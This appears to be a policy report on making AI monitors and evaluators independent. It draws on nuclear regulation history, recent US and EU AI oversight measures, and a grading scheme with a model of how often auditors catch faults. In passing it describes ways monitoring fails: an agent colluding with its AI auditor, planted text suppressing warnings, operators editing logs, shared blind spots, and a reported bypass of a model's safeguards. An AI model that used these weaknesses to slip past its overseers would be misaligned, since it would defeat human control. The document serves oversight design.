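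METR's November work supports the same point with real data. thezvi observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Adding the unreleased models made the acceleration clear and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Independence alone would not have given an outside analyst the decisive figures, which were inside the company.

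The right to publish determines what the public can infer when no report appears. If a company can block a report and nobody knows that the review took place, the public can infer nothing. Requiring the company to announce each review when it begins would make a missing report a warning, even though the report's contents stay secret. An announcement reveals no trade secrets, so the usual arguments for redaction don't apply to it. Companies should also have to announce when they send evaluators home early.

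Publishing a conclusion without the evidence is a middle position, and its usefulness depends on how settled the evaluator's methods are. Readers can accept an accountant's short statement because accountants apply known rules, and another accountant would probably reach the same result. AI evaluation has few such rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She thinks safety standards can't develop if the public has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Six weeks later, METR needed the kind of trust that she had argued against asking the public for.

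Bank inspectors in the United States keep most of their findings confidential, but banks still take them seriously because the regulator can impose changes. Publication matters most when the evaluator has no such power and must rely on customers, investors or politicians to respond. METR, for example, can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, but it can't require Anthropic to act.

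## Political separation

A state can make an AI company admit inspectors or withdraw a product, which no invited evaluator can do. But governments also have a stake in AI. *Political separation* means protecting a monitor from people who promote the technology it monitors, buy it, compete over it or rely on it to hold office.

One government can do all four. Suppose a state inspectorate oversees the coding-agent company. The inspectorate belongs to a ministry that gives grants to AI companies, the tax office uses the agent, and officials worry that a foreign rival will overtake the company. The governing party has also promised voters jobs at the company's new data centre. An inspector who finds a serious flaw would then bring unwelcome news to almost everyone above her, even if nobody in the government owns a share in the company.

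### Six questions about a state monitor

An assessor can ask:

- Who appoints the monitor's leaders? At least two institutions should have to agree, and terms should end at different times, so that one government can't replace everyone at once.
- Who can remove them? Removal should require misconduct or incapacity, on stated grounds that a court can check.
- Who sets the budget? It should not be a body that promotes the technology, and the money should be fixed for several years.
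- Who can give the monitor orders? Ministers may set general policy in public, but they should not be able to dictate a finding or end an investigation.
- What must the monitor publish? It should publish its standards and findings by a deadline, even if it has to leave out some details.
- Who else can look? At least one other body should have access to the same evidence, under leaders whom the same politician can't dismiss.

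Having several monitors gives less protection against political pressure if one person has power over all of them. Suppose a government could silence any one monitor 30% of the time. It could silence three monitors under separate control only 2.7% of the time. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, the figure could be close to 30%.

### One commission with two jobs

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from its reactors. The commission's regulators relied on its promotional side for safety research, and the managers there gave priority to developing a new type of reactor. At public hearings in 1972, some of the commission's experts contradicted its official position by expressing doubts about emergency cooling.

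In 1974 Congress divided the commission, giving promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy and licensing to the new NRC. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the reasoning was that promotion could sensibly stay with the president, but setting standards and granting licences had gone badly when mixed with politics and industry pressure. The law gave the NRC its own research office and five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party.

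After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook had survived the division and still influenced the NRC's work. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the older agency.

### Article 8 and Japan's regulator

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, makes a similar division an international obligation. Each member state must give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not define "effective" or require separate ministries. The convention has no penalties and relies on states to review one another's reports.

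Japan was a member, yet it kept its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulation and promotion during their careers. In 2007 an IAEA review team nevertheless concluded that the regulator was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, and suggested only that the law should reflect this more clearly. A power company disclosed in 2011 that the regulator had asked it, also in 2007, to arrange favourable questions at a public meeting.

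In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulators and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could do this, but the regulators had not made the owner fix the problem. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

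Separation alone might not have prevented the accident, since an independent regulator can also underestimate a tsunami. But this regulator had been warned and didn't use its power to act. In 2012 Japan set up a new regulator outside the ministry, with commissioners whose appointment needs parliament's consent, and restricted its staff from returning to bodies that promote nuclear power.

### The NRC since 2025

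In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now publishes draft rules only after it and the White House agree on them, and that the president decides if they can't agree. In May 2025 Trump also ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations.

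In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman told NPR, in *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". That may be true of a department that builds reactors, but a safety monitor has to be able to disagree with the direction others have chosen.

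Camacho cites three unnamed current officials who said that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction. Department of Energy officials also sit on a board that steers the rewriting of the NRC's rules, so an agency that promotes nuclear power is again helping to write the standards for regulating it. The NRC also lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year.

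Political control can slow a regulator down as well as hurry it. The administration says its changes will cut red tape and speed up construction, but so far White House review has also delayed rules that the industry wanted. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, and it was still under review the following February.

### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump dismissed Hanson, the law still allowed a president to remove NRC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A year later, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that such protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent.

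The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives all executive power to one elected president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will. An agency uses executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf.

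The Court ruled on one agency, but the Congressional Research Service describes similar protections elsewhere as on precarious legal footing. The Regulatory Review goes further and regards the NRC's independence as already gone. This is probably right, because the NRC issues binding rules and decides on licences. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenting judges asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

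The decision also probably prevents Congress from creating an AI regulator that issues binding rules and whose leaders the president can't dismiss. The Court left open whether Congress can protect the leaders of a body that exercises no executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of a monitor that examines AI systems and publishes its findings, but not those of one that can also order a company to stop.

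Congress could instead require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to agree, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. On a commission with three members from one party and two from the other, requiring four votes gives the minority a veto. For an AI monitor, Congress could sensibly require four votes to clear a dangerous model and only two to publish a warning. But such rules can paralyse a commission if a president leaves seats empty or the Senate refuses to fill them.

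The Regulatory Review argues that nuclear accidents are now more likely unless the courts, Congress, the industry and its insurers do more. Insurers, for example, could charge higher premiums to plant owners who can't show careful risk analysis. The prediction is plausible, but serious accidents are so rare that a few years without one would neither confirm nor refute it.

### Independence in law and in practice

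The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi measured the formal independence of European regulators. His index runs from 0 to 1 and averages scores from five groups of questions. These cover the terms on which the agency's head serves, the terms on which its board members serve, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and staff, and its powers to regulate.

Such an average can stay high despite a decisive weakness. Removal is one of several items in the two groups on leaders, so making every leader removable at will would lower the total by less than a tenth of the scale. The NRC would score almost the same after *Slaughter* as before, although a president who can dismiss its members can pressure them on nearly every decision.

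In 2007, Martino Maggetti used surveys of sixteen western European regulators to study how independent they were in practice. He asked, for example, how often people moved between the regulator and politics or industry, and how much outsiders influenced its budget and its decisions. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age, its ties to foreign counterparts and the number of political actors able to block changes in the law also mattered.

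Sixteen agencies are too few to show that the law makes no difference, and officials may overstate their own independence. But the NRC fits the finding, since Hanson lost his job while the legal protection was in force, and Camacho writes that the commission's formal power appears unchanged. An assessor therefore has to look at both the statute and what happened the last time a monitor displeased its government.

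### The US testing framework

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models before release. Developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their ability to attack or defend computer systems. Measuring this ability provides little evidence about whether a model does what its developers intend.

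Choosing the NSA creates a conflict of interest. The agency both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to use the abilities it assesses. The president can also dismiss its director.

The leading companies agreed to the framework in August, but the White House did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither term had a clear definition. A company would reportedly have to limit its own staff's use of a model during the review, which is promising because it would extend oversight to the period before release.

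In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some parts of the White House framework might have to stay secret but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

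National security is a weak reason for keeping every part of the government's review of AI models secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export rules have published thresholds for decades, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. With a published threshold for AI models, developers would know in advance whether they face a review.

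### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

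The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's evaluators, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, the department acted against its own evaluators' judgement.

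The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also gives the government's side. An unnamed senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private.

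According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Alignment with a country's interests, as its current government defines them, is different from alignment in the usual sense, and those interests can be redefined after the next election.

The known facts fit a real emergency, an overreaction and political pressure about equally well. The Pentagon, a potential customer, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is very critical of the administration and still accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

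The order also affected companies it did not name. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the government agreed. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no licensing requirement, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product may not feel free to refuse a request.

### The White House accord

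On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Each company promised four layers of oversight, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

The accord explicitly covers monitoring alignment during training and deployment, an advantage over the testing framework. But it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. This keeps the government in power from influencing the auditors' findings, but it lets competitors set the standards, and they share an interest in lenient ones. Trump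 called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn it into law.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers. The Commission's AI Office carries out this work. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) analyses a March 2026 draft of the detailed rules. Under the draft, the Commission could demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), to the computers that run it, and to anything the developer's own employees can access. It could also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal the tests, and could keep a model off the market as an interim measure.

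These powers go well beyond anything in the US framework. The draft is weaker on independence. It asks the Commission to consider an outside expert's ties to developers over the past 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency looks back three years and its food safety agency five. It requires no declaration of interests and no publication of results. Uuk recommends both, but would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028 because so few other people are qualified.

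The AI Office is also not separate from the Commission, which promotes European AI. No single national government can give the Commission orders, so the office has some protection from any one country's politics, but less from the Commission's interest in the success of European AI. By the standard of Article 8, its position looks uncomfortably like that of Japan's old nuclear regulator.

| Question | NRC before 2025 | NRC since *Slaughter* | US testing framework | EU AI Office (March draft) |
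|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | President and Senate | President and Senate | President and Senate, for the NSA's director | Commission |
| Who can remove? | President, for cause | President, probably at will | President, at will | Commission, under staff rules |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress | Congress | Congress | EU budget, through the Commission |
| Who can give orders? | No one, on safety decisions | White House reviews significant rules | President | Commission |
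| Duty to publish? | Yes | Yes, after White House review | None known | None for results |
| Who else can look? | Courts and Congress | Courts and Congress | Only agencies under the president have a known role | EU courts and an expert panel |

### Who should be able to compel a company

The case for a state monitor is that outside evaluators have little power over AI companies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio reports that OpenAI agreed to give it five working days to test the Astra model but gave it only four. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations. Evaluators who depend on invitations also can't test the models of a company that refuses to invite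 them, and that company may have the most to hide. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Opponents fear that a government would misuse the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if a company needs government approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or who blocks a competitor of a company his family has invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but if the rules were secret, nobody outside the government could confirm that they hadn't happened.

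Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate a monitor's power to compel access and publish its findings from the power to stop a product. Inspection and publication give a government little to bargain with, because inspection harms a company far less than a blocked release does. Most of the feared abuses require the power to stop a product. A democracy can therefore give the power to inspect and publish to a body well protected from politicians, and leave the power to stop products with officials who answer to voters. *Slaughter* seems to permit roughly this division. The drawback is that the officials may ignore the monitor's warnings.

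### Several monitors, courts and foreign partners

The Atlantic Council proposes such a division for the United States. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export control bureau could restrict a model only based on a written finding from CAISI. This would be better than the June procedure, but both bodies answer to the commerce secretary. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place oversight in a civilian-led framework, which would address the NSA's conflict of interest but not the president's power to dismiss officials.

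The effect of adding monitors depends on whether they can only inspect models or also block their release. Suppose three independent bodies each recognise 80% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones. If any one of them can block a release, they stop 99% of the dangerous models and 14% of the safe ones. If two have to agree, they stop 90% of the dangerous models and less than 1% of the safe ones. It makes sense to let any of the three publish a warning and to require two to agree on a ban.

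Courts can check a government that goes beyond the law, but they are slow. Before the withdrawal, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. The government then used export controls, Anthropic complied within hours, and the controls ended 18 days later. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence, but that limit would not have shortened these controls. It also proposes that the government send Congress a written finding of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours. That would have made more difference, because a judge could have compared the finding with the evidence.

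A president cannot dismiss a foreign monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But the order of 12 June covered every foreign national, so by its terms it also excluded British evaluators. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The British institute is also part of a ministry that promotes technology.

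A treaty could give foreign evaluators a right of access, as the IAEA's safeguards agreements do for nuclear inspectors. But it would be hard to get states to let rivals' citizens examine models with military uses, and international reviewers can be too trusting, as the IAEA's 2007 verdict on Japan showed. A company could take a smaller step without a treaty by giving institutes in two countries the same access on the same day and agreeing on publication dates in advance. Either government could still stop its own institute from publishing, but it would have to expect the other institute's report to appear.

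## Judging whether a monitor is independent enough

After examining a monitor's models, machines, managers and political ties, an assessor must decide whether anyone should rely on it. Many rules reduce this decision to yes or no. For example, the British government's AI risk management toolkit of September 2026 lets a public body treat some risks by having people "independent from the AI project team" test the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the body could then lower its risk score even if the testers used the same model family as the system and the operator could rewrite the logs.

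### Grades for people, components and evidence

In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading audits from 0 to 3 on each of three aspects: principal, substrate and evidence. The *principal* is whoever controls the auditor. The *substrate* is the technical components an AI system depends on, including its model, tools, filters and host. The *evidence* grade depends on whose tampering the auditor could detect. The scheme is meant for audits but also suits monitors, which do much the same job continuously.

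| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools, filters and host | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or host | Logs that the operator can change but the agent can't |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the operator hires and pays | Different model family, developer and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness |
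| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, a separate data path, and components that outsiders can verify | Records made inside attested hardware |

The principal grade roughly measures independence of interest, and the substrate grade roughly measures independence of failure. The evidence grade covers only part of independence of control, because even when the logs are perfectly protected, an operator can still deprive the monitor of what it needs to work or switch it off. The grades therefore don't replace the tests that cut the monitor's connections.

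If either side keeps its components secret, the substrate grade can't exceed 1, so undisclosed components in effect count as shared. Without this rule, an operator whose monitor shared everything with the agent could get a better grade by disclosing nothing. Developers will probably object, since they may have commercial reasons for secrecy.

The evidence grade is the lowest grade of any record that the conclusion depends on. The overall grade is the lowest of the principal, substrate and evidence grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 overall if it used the operator's model and relied on the agent's own account. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. For safety-critical systems, they suggest minimums of 3 for the principal, 2 for the substrate and 3 for the evidence.

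### Why the lowest grade decides

The argument for using the lowest grade has four premises:

1. An adversary wants the auditor to approve a system that doesn't deserve it.
2. The adversary can attack whichever of the three aspects it likes.
3. One success is enough. A captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor with the system's blind spots will miss what the system missed, and altered records can support any story.
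4. Equal grades on different scales stand for equal resistance to attack.

If all four hold, an auditor is only as trustworthy as its lowest grade, and averaging unequal grades overstates how trustworthy it is. For example, grades of 3, 3 and 0 average 2, which sounds adequate for a high-risk system, but an adversary only has to exploit the weakness graded 0.

The first two premises don't apply to accidents, because nobody chooses where they happen. Few deliberate attackers can use all three routes. A coding agent may exploit a blind spot it shares with its monitor, but it can't rewrite the monitor's employment contracts. A manager can put pressure on the staff and edit the log, but may not know which mistakes both models overlook. A better method is to name the adversary first and then take the lowest of the grades that matter against it. The third premise is also too strong for the substrate,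 because sharing a model makes a joint miss more likely but not certain.

Older security standards have used the same rule. Laboratories rate cryptographic hardware and software in 11 areas for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the lowest rating in any graded area becomes the overall rating. According to NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents*, the certificate also lists the separate ratings, and one of these may matter more than the overall rating, depending on where the product is used. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2013) applied the rule to people logging in to government services. At the highest of its four levels, users needed a hardware device with an overall cryptographic rating of at least 2 and a physical security rating of at least 3. An AI regulator could similarly require a modest overall grade and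 a higher minimum grade for evidence.

NIST later replaced the single level for logins with separate levels for checking who people are, authenticating them and passing the result between organisations. NIST (2022) explains that the single level had tied the first two together, so an agency that wanted a secure login also had to collect and protect personal information it might not need. IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control systems, likewise has separate levels for seven groups of requirements. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) notes that demanding the same level in every group would sometimes impose unnecessary requirements.

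*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes another kind of verdict, with four assurance levels. An audit at the first level typically takes a few weeks and relies mainly on the access that paying customers have, plus some private information. At the second level, it takes at least months and includes internal documents and staff interviews. At the third, it lasts for years, and the auditor has full access to the models and authority to examine anything of concern. These levels mostly describe how much an auditor sees and for how long, rather than how independent the auditor is. An auditor with full access may still be looking at altered records, so a report should give both the assurance level and the degree of independence.

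### What the model predicts

Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a mathematical model of how much different auditors would find. It covers only faults that the watched system has already missed:

P(found and reported) = reporting probability × catch rate × evidence gate

The principal grade sets the reporting probability, which is 0%, 60%, 90% or 100% for grades 0 to 3. The substrate grade sets the catch rate. The model assigns the four substrate grades beta factors of 90%, 70%, 46% and 5%. When each side misses 10% of faults, the joint-miss formula converts these to catch rates of about 10%, 29%, 51% and 86%. The evidence gate is 1 if the records are good enough to reveal the fault and 0 otherwise.

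The model's example is an agent that checks a company's purchases. Four kinds of fault can occur: text planted in a supplier's note suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice has altered payment details, an operator edits the log afterwards, or the agent secretly coordinates with an AI auditor. The auditor can detect the last two only with an evidence grade of at least 2.

| Arrangement | Principal, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Average found | Worst case |
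|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, editable logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, editable logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

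The internal team in the first row catches about 10% of the faults it could see and reports 60% of those, so it reports 5.9% of them overall. It finds none of the other two kinds, which halves its average. The regulator's auditor is excellent on the first two kinds and useless on the others, so an adversary would edit the log. The auditor's average of 46.5% would be a reasonable summary only if nobody were choosing the faults.

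These percentages are calculated from chosen parameters, and nobody has measured them on a real agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the 5.9% could range from 2.0% to 15.7% with plausible inputs. The zeros are more robust because they don't depend on the reporting probabilities or beta factors. They depend only on the assumption that an auditor can't detect changes to a log that its keeper can rewrite without a trace.

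### Objections to the grades and the model

Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the fourth premise is a requirement on the scales, and that nothing yet shows the scales meet it. Each scale only ranks arrangements, so splitting one level in two could change an overall grade even if the audit stayed the same. For example, an auditor graded 1 for principal, 2 for substrate and 3 for evidence has its lowest grade for principal. But in the model it reports 60% of the faults it catches and catches only 51% of all faults, so the substrate is its weaker point.

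As a result, the suggested minimum can rule out the better arrangement. The internal team with different technology and attested records fails the high-risk minimum because of its principal grade, but does better than that minimum in the worst case, at 51.6% against 45.8%. It also does slightly better than the minimum for safety-critical systems, which reaches 50.9%. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If internal teams reported less than about 53% of the faults they caught, instead of the assumed 60%, the high-risk minimum would do better.

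Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 1,158 pairs of possible arrangements whose overall grades differed. The higher-graded arrangement had the better worst case in 70.5% of pairs and the poorer worst case in 5.4%. The rest were ties, nearly all at zero. They therefore treat the suggested minimums as placeholders and ask auditors to publish all three grades.

The case against adding more monitors from the same family is also uncertain, because the measured correlation gives only an upper bound for the floor of shared failures. With the highest possible floor, a second such monitor would barely reduce the 5% of faults that get past both the agent and the first monitor. In a standard model where faults vary smoothly in difficulty, it would reduce them to 3.2%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the figures in the table, because every arrangement there has a single auditor.

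The model includes no penalty for false alarms, so more auditing always looks better. Ghanem and Al-Bander say this penalty is the next thing to add, and their protocol already requires auditors who have measured their performance to report false alarms along with detection rates.

A record that nobody has altered may also contain too little information to reveal the harm. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) derives a limit for any monitor that sees one record of one run, however capable it is. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless runs, can't exceed

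½ + ½ × D

where D measures how far the records of harmful and harmless runs differ, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they never overlap. With a D of 0.4, the best possible monitor reaches 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, an answer that leaks another customer's data may look perfectly ordinary until someone compares it with a second run. Signing the record wouldn't help.

The scheme has had only one outside application so far, in which a company that sells verification infrastructure gave itself a 2 for principal and a 2 for evidence. The company acknowledged that, under the scheme's rules, these grades count as a claim from an auditor with a principal grade of 0.

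### Grading the coding-agent company

The coding-agent company's monitoring staff report to the head of product, so the principal grade is 1. The monitor shares the agent's model family and cluster. If it also shares the version and tools, the substrate grade is 0. The evidence grade is 1 if the company has moved the log out of the agent's reach.

The company is considering three changes. It could send the log's root to an outside witness, buy a monitor from another developer and run it with separate tools and hosting, or pay an outside firm to run the monitoring. The table applies the model, with the same four kinds of fault, to each change and to the combinations that include the witness.

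| Change | Principal, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Average found | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside witness | 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Different monitor | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 15.3% | 0% |
| Outside firm | 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Witness and different monitor | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 37.9% | 30.6% |
| Witness and outside firm | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
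| All three | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |

The witness matters most, because it is the only single change that lifts the worst case above zero, and it is probably also the cheapest. But it leaves the overall grade at 0, whereas using a different monitor raises the grade to 1 without improving the worst case. A company that spent its money to improve its grade would therefore choose the different monitor, which is the wrong choice. The same problem appears across the full set of arrangements. In 62 pairs, the poorer arrangement has the higher grade, and 54 of those pairs compare a different model with editable logs to a same-family model with protected logs.

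The witness comes first whatever probabilities are assumed, but this ranking depends on the threat model. If a company worries only about the agent's honest mistakes and is sure that nobody will edit the log, the witness adds nothing and the different monitor becomes the best single change. It would find 30.6% of the faults that the agent missed, compared with 8.9% for the outside firm. Few companies can be sure that nobody will edit the log, particularly when it may show that a manager ignored an alarm.

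The choice of a second step is much less certain. Once the witness is in place, a different monitor does much better in the model than an outside firm, but this result depends on the assumption that 90% of a same-family monitor's misses have causes it shares with the agent. If that share were below about 65%, the outside firm would be the better second step. If Kohli's average correlations (0.44 within model families and 0.39 between them) replaced the assumed values, the worst case would be about 30% with the witness alone, 33% with the witness and a different monitor, and 45% with the witness and an outside firm.

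Kohli's figures don't settle the matter either, because the within-family average rests on only two pairs of models, which judged short texts. A monitor that also shares the agent's version and tools may share more of its misses. What the two models read may matter more than who made them. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that AI monitors wrongly approved the same payments when they shared a source of evidence, whatever their model family. The coding-agent company could reach a substrate grade of 2 even if its new monitor read the same log as the old one.

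The assumption about outside firms is also doubtful. In the model, an auditor that the operator hires and pays reports 90% of what it catches. Gujarat's pollution auditors were hired and paid the same way, and they reported about 12% of the plants that broke the particulate limit. At that rate, hiring an outside firm would be worse than keeping the internal team, if that team really reports 60%. The company would do better to have its board or an insurer choose the firm and pay it a fixed fee.

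Before replacing the monitor, the company could collect a few hundred faults that the agent is known to have missed and test both the current and proposed monitors on them. The difference between their catch rates would replace the least certain number in the calculation.

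## When monitoring should be under independent control

Grades show how independent a monitor is, but not when an operator should have to give up control of it. Independent control means that someone other than the operator decides how the monitor works and who receives its findings. It costs money, takes time and exposes secrets, so anyone arguing for it has to identify where an operator's own monitoring isn't good enough.

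### The argument and its premises

The argument for independent control has four premises:

1. The operator gains when the monitor stays silent.
2. Outsiders can't find out later what the monitor missed.
3. The harm is severe, irreversible or falls on people other than the operator.
4. The watched system can influence the monitor or the people who maintain it.

The first premise is true of almost every operator, because almost every alarm costs something. Yet most companies test their own products tolerably well, since faults reach customers and the company then pays for them. A simple calculation shows when this stops working. Let C be the cost of acting on an alarm, p the chance that the alarm is real, and H the harm if it is real and the operator ignores it. Counting everyone's losses, acting is worthwhile when

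p × H > C

An operator that considers only its own losses compares C with a smaller number, p × q × s × H, where q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the ignored alarm and s is the share of the harm the operator then pays for.

Suppose an alarm at the coding-agent company has a 10% chance of being real, the harm would be $2 million, and delaying the release costs $50,000. The expected harm is $200,000, so the company should delay. But if outsiders trace only half of such failures to the company, and it pays for only a fifth of the harm from those, ignoring the alarm costs it $20,000 on average, which is less than the cost of delaying. Many managers would delay anyway, but a rule has to cover those who wouldn't.

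The second premise lowers q and the third lowers s. Severe harm lowers s even where the law makes the operator fully liable, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion causes $20 billion of harm, it bears at most 5% of the cost. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues similarly write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that when companies design tests for their own models, the risk from this conflict of interest depends on how large the danger is and whether outsiders can verify the tests.

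Irreversible harm is a problem even if outsiders trace every failure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. An industry can't learn this way from an accident it can't recover from, and fining the operator afterwards would not undo the harm.

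The fourth premise can hold even if the operator is honest, but the operator can usually deal with the problem on its own by separating the monitor from the agent. The premise justifies outside control only when the operator has no staff or tools beyond the agent's influence. This could happen if one model wrote the monitor's code, summarised its alarms for managers and drafted their replies.

| Premises that hold | What they justify |
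|---|---|
| 1 only | In-house monitoring, with liability for harm |
| 1 and 2 | Occasional outside audits |
| 1 and 3 | Liability and insurance if money can repair the harm; outside checks beforehand if it can't |
| 2 and 3 | A second in-house team that reports separately, to catch honest mistakes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Outside control of at least part of the monitoring |
| 4 only | Separation from the watched system, which the operator can usually provide |

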